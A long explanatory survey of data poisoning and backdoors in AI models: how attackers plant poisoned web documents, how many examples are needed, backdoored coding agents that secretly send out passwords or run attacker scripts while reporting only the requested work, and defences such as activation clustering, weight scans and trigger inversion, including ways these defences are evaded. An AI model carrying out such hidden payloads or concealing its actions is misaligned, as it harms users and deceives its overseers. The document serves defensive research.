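The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Earlier research targeted Wikipedia, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. They studied a broader route, in which the attacker posts text on many web pages that belong to other people. The text then has to survive both the crawl that collects the pages and the developer's filters.

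Souly and colleagues ran smaller experiments to see whether the finding depended on the payload or the stage of training. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

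Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the rule. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours in models with up to 13 billion weights. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours require more examples.

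### Whether the number holds for other backdoors

More complicated behaviours do seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. Once the system date reached a certain year, the agent added a command that sent the user's passwords to the attacker, but reported only the work the user had asked for. Over 161 runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%.

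Every run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations failed, as did every run in which exactly 750 made up 49% of the data. Runs began to succeed often at about 1,000. The number of poisoned conversations therefore mattered more than their share of the data, as in the 250-document study, but the number needed was several times higher.

Their runs also show that clean data help an attacker, because clean examples teach the model when to leave the malicious command out. A model that misbehaves on ordinary requests is easy to catch. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

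An inspector may not be able to detect poisoning from the developer's training log, which records how the model's error (the "loss") fell during training. In four runs that differed only in their random seeds, the final losses were within 0.007 of one another, while attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Hughes and colleagues built 28 backdoors to test their trigger sweep and found no simple pattern in which ones worked. Backdoors meant to cause wrong classifications worked 100% of the time, or close to it, in models with 1 and 4 billion weights, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. But that model was among the easiest to backdoor so that it stopped refusing harmful requests.

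*Kerkoporta* (2026) comes closest to a challenge. It describes backdoors in coding agents that write out their reasoning before they act. For one payload, poisoning up to 10% of the training data produced some success on tasks like those in training but none on other tasks. The paper reports these results by share, so they don't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned examples was responsible. They do show that a backdoor can work on familiar tasks and fail on others, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the tasks tested. The backdoors that worked on new tasks depended on poisoned examples whose reasoning named the trigger and the payload. Without that reasoning, success on new tasks almost disappeared. An inspector with access to the training data could search for such passages.

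### Poison that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied poisoning across every stage of training an agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training, in which the models first imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally got rewards for completing computer tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time.

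One version of the trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear in a normal request on that company's machines. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

| Weights | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
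|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. On a set of ordinary command-line tasks, the finished agents never issued the malicious command. Testing before post-training would not have helped much either, because the backdoor seldom appeared until clean training taught the model the conversational format.

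The poisoned data was also hard to recognise. The researchers compared sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour with ordinary technical prose, such as change logs, that stated the rule as a fact. With the ordinary-text trigger, the prose worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. A filter that looks for suspicious dialogues would therefore miss the more effective attack.

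At 0.1%, however, the attacker had to plant about half a million short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger and 0% without it. That result comes from a single run, which still used ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack. The two studies don't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial coding agent. The rise with model size should worry developers of larger models, although these experiments don't show whether it continues beyond 4 billion weights.

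Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough for over 90% attack success after fine-tuning. But when the researchers poisoned 0.5% and then trained on clean pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor stopped working in models of three sizes. This is probably because the later training dealt with harmful requests, the behaviour that the backdoor affected, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean stages contradicted the planted rule about file paths. The older pretraining study with 0.1% poison fits this explanation. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, its backdoors for producing gibberish, shifting beliefs and stealing prompts outlasted post-training, but one for overriding refusals persisted less strongly.

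Attackers can also target post-training directly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, describes such attacks on coding agents. It explains how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine, among other malicious actions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, which other developers often use as a starting point. Reading every example in a fine-tuning dataset will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint.

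### Two ways to find poisoned examples

An inspector who has the training data can look for examples that the model handles differently from others with the same label. The two classic methods, both from 2018, use the network's internal states, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. A backdoored network classifies both a stop sign with a yellow square and a real speed limit sign as speed limit signs, but for different reasons, so its internal states may differ between the two.

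Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the values in the last layer before the answer.
3. Sort the examples by label, and compress each list of values to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into the two groups that fit the numbers best.
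5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the procedure always produces two groups, even from clean data. A quick test is to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70/30, while in poisoned classes the smaller group roughly matched the poisoned share. A second test, the silhouette score, measures how distinct the groups are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and have it classify that group. If it classifies most of the "speed limit signs" as stop signs, their labels are probably false.

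The method found nearly all the poisoned examples in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the review data, it formed one group of 4,798 reviews and another of 479, and the most prominent word in the smaller group was the trigger. Sorting the raw digit images in the same way, without a network, was only 58.6% accurate.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for a direction instead of two groups:

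1. Train a network on the untrusted data, and collect the internal values for every example with a given label.
2. Subtract the average, so that each example becomes a deviation from the norm for its label.
3. Find the single direction along which the deviations vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance along that direction.
5. Remove the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples thought possible, and retrain.

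Each example's score is its squared distance from the average, which makes a small group far from the rest stand out. If 95 clean examples are at 0 along that direction and five poisoned ones are at 10, the average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.5² = 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 9.5² = 90.25.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. The method often removed all of them. In one of its poorer results, it missed 57 of 250, but too few poisoned images remained for the model to learn the rule, and after retraining the trigger worked 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2%.

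### When these methods fail

Both methods need the network to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and an attacker can prevent that. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images closely resembled the class whose label they carried. The researchers told the spectral method which class to examine and let it flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half in its best. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed that a range of older attacks left a visible separation between poisoned and clean examples. They then designed attacks that weakened the link between trigger and label and varied the trigger. Defences that relied on the separation performed poorly against these attacks.

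Subtle triggers can be hard to detect even without such planning. Guo and colleagues note that clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues caught some single-pixel triggers, so the outcome seems to depend on the network and the method. Clustering doesn't help detect natural backdoors, the weaknesses that models learn by accident. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of only clean images got higher suspicion scores than sets that included images with natural triggers.

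Rare poison is a further problem. Chen and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of a class, and Tran and colleagues about 5% or more. Tran and colleagues proved that their method works if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned examples is at least

6 × (spread)² / (poisoned share).

If 5% of the training data is poisoned, the distance between the averages must be about 11 times the spread for the proof to apply. At 0.00016%, the share in the largest model of the 250-document study, it must be over 1,900 times the spread. The proof therefore gives little assurance when the share is that small, though the method may still work at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient for success but not necessary.

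Both methods also sort examples by label, so they suit classifiers, including classifiers of computer code, better than models pretrained on web text, which has no labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for every attack tested to succeed completely. For pretraining text, developers mostly have to rely on choosing good sources and filtering, and the filter must be extremely thorough. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents, a filter that removes 95% of them still leaves 250.

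A search that finds nothing is therefore moderate evidence against crude poisoning of a labelled dataset, but only weak evidence against poisoning of a large language model. In both cases, the search covers only the data that the developer handed over.

### Whether a buyer can verify the training run

A dishonest developer could hand over clean data and train on something else. The obvious check is to repeat the training from the developer's record and compare the weights. The record must include the data in their exact order, the code, the settings, the random seed and preferably checkpoints saved during training. Some open projects publish nearly all of this. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training from the middle because its makers had released the code, the checkpoints and the internal state of the training program.

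Besides the expense, the obstacle is that chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. If a chip keeps three significant digits, then

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition disappears
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101

Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors. The order of addition, which affects rounding, varies between chip models and sometimes between runs on the same chip. Each training step builds on the one before, so these small differences grow, and a mismatch between the original training run and a repeat of it doesn't by itself prove fraud.

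In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed a check that takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. The developer saves regular checkpoints. The auditor picks a few, repeats the training from each to the next, and accepts results that are close enough to the saved ones. But a dishonest developer can exploit that margin of error. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang and colleagues (2023) found ways to make false records that passed the check.

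Small additions would be hard to catch even without a false record. Suppose a developer secretly scatters 250 poisoned documents through the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-weight model, and an auditor repeats 10 of the run's 1,000 segments. About 22% of the segments contain a poisoned document, so the auditor has a 92% chance of repeating at least one that does. But adding one document of 1,680 tokens to a segment of 260 million will change the weights very little, quite possibly by less than rounding does.

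*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a model. In the paper's procedure, the developer commits to the data and the random seed, so that neither can change afterwards. The auditor then tests the model's checkpoints. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has yet to see, so if a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the developer claims to have just used, the developer probably left that data out. The test takes little compute because the auditor only has to run the model. However, it works on declared data, and an auditor can't test for secret documents without having them.

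Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the tolerance altogether in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their developer calculated with extra digits, rounded at fixed points and recorded which way borderline values were rounded. An auditor who followed the record got exactly the same weights on three different types of Nvidia chip. Any difference then points to a departure from the declared run, but the training is slower and the auditor still has to repeat it.

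A cryptographic proof spares the auditor that work. The developer's computer produces a short mathematical certificate showing that it carried out each step correctly on the committed data, and it can do so without revealing the data. With Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, checking the certificate took about 0.13 seconds. Producing it took 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images, on a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, producing the proof for a single pass through 50,000 images would take about 33 days.

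| Method | Tested on | Main cost | Reveals omitted data? | Reveals added data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of the run, with a tolerance | Image networks of up to about 25 million weights | Storing checkpoints, partial retraining | If the omission is large | If the addition is large |
| Testing for recently seen data | Language models of up to 1 billion weights | Running the model on samples | Yes, unless small | No |
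| Exact repetition | The smallest GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights | Slower training, then a full repeat | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof | An image network of 10 million weights | 15 minutes per training step | Yes | Yes |

The largest of these models had less than a tenth as many weights as the largest model in the 250-document study. The two methods that can reveal a small addition were tested on models at most a hundredth the size of that study's largest, so a buyer can't expect a seller to supply such a proof for a large commercial model.

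### What an insider could still do

Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared data and code produced the weights. If an employee slips 250 poisoned documents into the dataset before the developer commits to it, the proof will confirm that the model was trained on them. Banerjee, of the policy research group IAPS, points out that someone with access to the training data can poison it without leaving obvious traces in the final model. For some kinds of model, researchers have proved that nobody can find certain backdoors in a practical amount of time by examining the weights. The only evidence may then be in the dataset, where someone would still have to recognise it.

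An insider can also plant a backdoor without touching the data, by altering the model directly during training. When several organisations share a training run, each may handle only some of the model's layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), a participant who controlled one group of layers repeatedly added small changes to them while the others trained normally. The backdoor worked up to 94% of the time, and still over 60% of the time after safety training. Inspecting the shared data would have found nothing, but repeating the run exactly would have exposed the changes.

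The record must also cover all of the model's training, from the initial weights to the version the buyer receives. A company that fine-tunes someone else's checkpoint can prove its own part of the training without knowing whether the checkpoint already had a backdoor. Anyone who can alter the weights after training can bypass the procedure, so the buyer needs to confirm that the fingerprint of the last recorded checkpoint matches the delivered model.

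## Scanning the weights without running the model

A buyer who cannot get a training record may still have the weights. In weight analysis, a program computes statistics directly from the weights and compares them with the same statistics from models whose history the inspector knows. This requires no training data, test inputs or guess about the trigger. Much of the evidence on how well it works comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme.

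### How TrojAI tested detectors

According to the official page for IARPA's *TrojAI* programme, the agency presented its plan to researchers in February 2019 and took proposals until July. Work began in 2020. A 2022 extension added more kinds of AI and the task of removing backdoors, and the final report came out in January 2026. Teams led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International wrote the detectors. NIST and three other organisations built the test models and ran the tests. They assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outsider and never sees how it was trained.

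The testers planted most backdoors by poisoning training data. Their triggers included coloured polygons on traffic signs, phrases in a text and a filter that tinted a whole photograph. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, or only in one colour or position. The testers often put such a trigger on other signs and left those labels correct, so that the model would learn the exact rule. In one set of language models, the trigger made the model answer the question properly and then advertise a fictional product.

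| Kind of AI | Models | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller text models | 6,882 | Judging whether a review is positive |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | Recognising traffic signs |
| Cybersecurity models | 2,568 | Spotting malicious PDFs or network traffic |
| Agents trained by reward | 1,912 | Crossing a simulated world |
| Object detectors | 918 | Finding each vehicle in a street scene |
| Large language models | 194 | Following written instructions |

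Large language models made up 1% of the total, and the biggest had 9 billion weights, so TrojAI's results are mostly about models much smaller than today's chatbots.

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and models. NIST published some of a round's models with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept others hidden for scoring. In most rounds it held back a further set to check for overfitting, which remained a problem. Each team submitted its detector as software, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection. The team could not examine the hidden models by hand, so the scores measured only the software's performance.

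### From a table of numbers to a verdict

A backdoor can leave a mark in the weights because the model has to store an extra rule. The mark is easiest to see in an image classifier whose trigger sends every image to the same class. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the row for the attacker's class tends to collect unusually large positive weights. A team from the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and applied Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. If five rows add up to 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 4.7, then

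Q = (4.7 − 2.2) / (4.7 − 1.8) = 0.86.

With five values, a result above about 0.71 is unlikely to be chance, so the last class deserves a closer look.

Other backdoors leave fainter marks across many layers. To find those, an inspector needs a collection of reference models, some clean and some backdoored, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute statistics for each table of weights in every reference model, such as the largest value, the average, the spread and the singular values. Singular values are the strengths of the separate patterns that add up to the table.
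2. Remove the effect of neuron order.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

The second step, sorting, is necessary because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes where the weights appear in the file but not the model's answers. Suppose one model stores 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and an equivalent one stores 0.9, 0.4, 0.2. A program that compares them position by position finds three differences. After sorting, both lists read 0.2, 0.4, 0.9. Averages and maximums don't depend on the order, but some detectors use individual weights and need the sorting.

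Reese and colleagues report that, on a public set of image classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognise traffic signs. But sorting also discards each weight's position. TrojAI's testers had fine-tuned some image models from public ones, so the models' neurons still lined up, and for one design sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. An inspector should therefore find out whether the suspect model and the reference models come from the same original model before choosing a method.

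### Results by round

The table gives the ROC-AUC of two detectors. One used summary statistics of the weights. The other used a weighted sum of up to 1,000 of the most informative individual weights.

| Round | Task | Summary statistics | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.99 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
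| 14 | Agents trained by reward | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Agents trained by reward | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – |

These are good scores for a method that never runs the model, but they vary a lot even within a task. The weighted sum was nearly perfect on one object detection round and close to chance on another, where the best rival detector scored 0.93. The drop could be because the harder round had fewer reference models, 121 across three designs instead of 144 across two, or because it had a wide mix of triggers.

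The choice of statistics also matters, and a scan may fail only because it measured the wrong ones. On malicious PDFs, SRI's team scored 0.67 with histograms of the weights and singular values, and 0.80 with a network that learned its own features from the raw weights. Another team scored 0.99 with summary statistics it chose itself on the first malware round, which used the same kind of model.

Speed depends on the size of the models and the number of statistics. The summary-statistics detector took about ten minutes for all the models in the first malware round and 34 hours for the object detectors in round 13.

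Most of TrojAI's official backdoors also worked very reliably, which may make the detectors look better than they are. To qualify for a language model round in April 2024, a trigger had to work over 95% of the time. The four best detectors of any type all had perfect scores on that round's 12 hidden models. The testers then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly that of guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, scores typically fell by less than 0.05.

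### Why large models and small reference sets cause trouble

A larger model has more weights to spread a backdoor over. If a trigger has to add 7 points of evidence, as in the simple sign classifier described earlier, ten weights must each supply 0.7, which might stand out, but ten thousand weights need only 0.0007 each, which ordinary variation between models can easily hide. A huge network with an easy main task also has plenty of spare capacity for another rule, while a network that needs nearly all its capacity for a hard task has little.

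In an experiment with one dataset and one type of trigger, Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as the models grew. They caution that the larger networks also had different designs and produced more statistics for the classifier to process.

Those extra statistics are a problem when there are few reference models. Suppose an inspector has six clean and six backdoored models and computes a statistic unrelated to backdoors. The chance that it ranks all six models of one kind above all six of the other is 2 in 924, or about 1 in 460. If the inspector computes 1,000 such statistics, about two will separate the models perfectly by luck. A classifier trained on those two will make no errors on the reference set but do no better than chance on new models.

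More reference models would solve this, but large ones are expensive to make. TrojAI released 1,656 models for one round on reviews, but only 12 and 11 for its two rounds on large language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Trigger inversion, described in the next section, held up better as the models grew.

### Comparing a model with its declared original

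Many suppliers say which public model they started from. An inspector can download that model from its developer, check its fingerprint, confirm that both models have the same layers, and subtract one set of weights from the other. If every difference is zero, the supplier did not change the weights. If only a few neurons differ, the supplier should have to explain why.

Subtracting a reference model removes much of the ordinary variation that hides a backdoor. In TrojAI's tests of the weighted-sum detector, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the easier object detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering round. It made little or no difference on the other rounds.

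The weakness of subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones is that honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats, and somebody slips in a few hundred poisoned examples. Training on the mixture changes many weights slightly. If one weight rises by 0.012, the chats might account for all of it, or for 0.011 with the poison adding 0.001. The subtraction shows only the total. To judge whether that total is normal, the inspector needs other honest fine-tunes of the same original on similar data, which again raises the problem of finding enough reference models. Khilar's success in reading trigger tokens from the weights shows that useful evidence can survive fine-tuning, though only in small models so far.

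The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, because the subtraction cancels it. Rounding alone makes a model converted to fewer digits per weight differ from its original almost everywhere.

### Microsoft's detector for edited neurons

An attacker who can write to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without any training, by altering a handful of neurons. Comparing the model with the original works well for detecting such edits. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study published in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and rounding change weights broadly, while this kind of edit changes a few of them a great deal. They therefore advise model hubs to check each upload against its declared original.

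The researchers also tested whether an inspector could find the edits without the original model. They collected 114 edited versions of three language models, which had between 8 and 31 billion weights, and 103 unedited public models. For each model, a program took five measurements from the last layer of the type that the edits alter. Two identify neurons whose weights are unusually large or small compared with their neighbours'. AI agents had used similar clues when they inspected edited models. The other three are based on how the edit works, and include whether a neuron pushes the model strongly towards one token. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 151 of the models to combine the measurements into a probability that a model had been edited, then tested it on the other 66.

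| Measurements used | Edited models flagged (of 35) | Clean models flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| The two inspired by AI agents | 32 | 10 |
| The three based on the edit's design | 28 | 3 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

With all five, the detector caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Because the test included only 31 clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

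The researchers also gave each model to two AI agents, which had up to two hours to study the weights and could also run the model. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the 103 clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

This is much better than TrojAI's experience would suggest for models of this size, probably because the edit concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons and the detector's designers knew where to look. The detector probably won't catch backdoors that a model learned from poisoned data, which can spread over many layers without making any one neuron look odd. It might catch other edits that rewrite individual neurons in the same layer, but even that is uncertain. The edited models were all variants of the same three originals,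 and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so nearly every edited test model would have had close variants in the training set. Zeng and colleagues tested only this family of edits and say that the detector still needs trials on others.

### Scanning adapters

People who customise a language model often share only a small add-on file called a LoRA adapter, which stores a compact set of changes to add to the original weights. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a full set of changes would contain 16 million numbers. An adapter can instead store two thin tables, of 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, whose product gives the changes. Together they hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

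An adapter is easier to scan than a whole model because it contains only the changes to the original. For *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of four tables of changes in one layer, 20 numbers in all. Several of these measure how much a single pattern dominates the changes. If a table's singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest pattern accounts for 80% of the total. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it accounts for 40%. A backdoor rule such as "when this word appears, print that message" is simple, so the researchers expected it to make one pattern more dominant.

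The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. Each detector then correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. But the new adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector. No single statistic worked best for all three models, so a detector built for one model family may fail on another. Zero false alarms in 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

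*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on attack types and datasets absent from its training, and found that strong results on familiar attacks did not necessarily carry over. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger may face an attack the detector has not seen, since the stranger chooses it. Security companies are nevertheless starting to work on checks for backdoored adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, describes a two-stage method for use before deployment.

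### A fast check for image classifiers

For image classifiers, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much quicker test that doesn't need a reference set for each design, though it does run a small part of the model. An image classifier has a long first part that turns a picture into a list of features, and a short last part, the head, that turns the features into a score for each class. The test feeds random numbers straight into the head. A clean head should spread its answers fairly evenly across the classes. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that lead to the attacker's class, so the head picks that class far more often than it should.

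Yu and colleagues tested this method on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 14 network designs and 21 types of attack. It caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. At 12.69 milliseconds per model, it could screen 100,000 models in about 21 minutes. They estimate that it is more than 30,000 times faster than typical methods that reconstruct a trigger.

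This is stronger evidence than the adapter results, because the test covered many more attacks. But the method depends on a head that chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it does not apply directly to a language model whose payload is a sequence of tokens, or to a face recognition model that outputs a list of numbers for comparing faces.

### When a weight scan is the right choice

A weight scan makes most sense for anyone with many models to screen and access to their files, such as a model hub or a company that approves downloads for its staff. It works best on small models with a familiar design, or on adapters for a common original model, where the inspector can collect or make dozens of clean and backdoored examples. An inspector with only one model to judge should first compare it with its declared original, if there is one. For a customised version of a large language model, that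 comparison is likely more useful than a general scan, especially for detecting direct edits to the weights.

The method is a poor choice for a large language model of unknown ancestry. Applying a detector to a converted model is also risky if the detector's reference models were not converted in the same way. Reese and colleagues warn that rounding the weights, or removing some of them to save space, can imitate a backdoor's traces or hide them. They also note that an attacker who knows which statistics the inspector uses can adjust the weights to look normal.

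A classifier of this kind outputs only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Even when it correctly flags a model, it doesn't identify the trigger or the payload, so an inspector who wants to prove to the supplier that the backdoor exists still has to find an input that activates it.

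## Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to find an input that sets off the backdoor, which a weight scan can't provide. The inspector picks an answer that an attacker might want, and a program searches for the smallest change to ordinary inputs that makes the model give that answer. This usually takes far more computing time than a weight scan, but if the search succeeds, anyone can try the input it finds.

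### Finding the smallest change

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version for image classifiers. For each label, the inspector finds the smallest change that makes the model give every picture that label, then looks for a label that needs an unusually small change. Making a clean model read every picture as a stop sign requires altering a large part of each picture, but if a small yellow square triggers a backdoor that leads to "stop", adding that square to each picture is enough.

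The inspector needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

If the old brightness is 50, the pattern's is 250 and the mask is 0.8, the new brightness is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 250 = 210. Fractional masks let the program search in small steps. It calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the result, moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves it, and repeats.

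For a target label t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over the clean images. Here x′ is an image with the change applied, f is the model, and ℓ measures how far its answer is from t. The sum of the mask values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how much a small change matters compared with a successful one. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the change still sends more than 99% of the images to t.

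Suppose a model has ten labels, and the searches produce changes of 95, 100, 105, 98, 102, 107, 90, 101, 99 and 20 pixels. The median is 99.5. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that value, is 3.5. Each label's score is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The last label scores 79.5 / (1.4826 × 3.5), or about 15, against a usual cut-off of 2. The label that needs 90 pixels scores 1.8, so it is not flagged. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the last label would score only about 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

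Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored image models, four of which recognised faces. In each model, the label with the smallest change scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. The reconstructed triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time.

The recovered triggers did not always look like the attacker's. In the traffic sign model, the attacker used a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a patch of about 15 pixels in the same place. In two other models, the attacker had designed triggers of about 3,500 pixels to excite particular neurons. For these, the search found patches of 311 and 574 pixels in a different part of the image. An inspector can therefore show that a model has a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

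Search time grows with the number of labels. For a model with 1,283 labels, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping early on unpromising labels cut this to 1.3 hours, but the full search on larger models could take 17 days. The search also wrongly flagged 23 labels in the 1,283-label model. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values fall far enough below the middle to score above 2 by chance, which would be 29 labels out of 1,283. When a model has many labels, a score slightly above 2 is only a reason to look more closely.

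### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is small, looks the same every time, works on every input and leads to only a few labels. An attacker can break any of these conditions. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that earlier methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Their tool, FeatureRE, also searches the model's internal states, where even a complicated trigger may have a simple, consistent effect. Reese and colleagues report that FeatureRE detected backdoors with 93% accuracy.

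If a trigger works on only one class of image, the inspector has to try ordered pairs of classes, and 100 classes make 9,900 pairs. For object detectors, the inspector also has to work out where in the scene to put the patch. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. A tool called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by choosing a few likely pairs of classes and concentrating on the most promising places in the image.

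Some triggers have two parts. A model that answers questions about pictures might misbehave only if the picture contains a patch and the question contains a certain word. Searching for both parts together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.60 to 0.92 on a set of such models.

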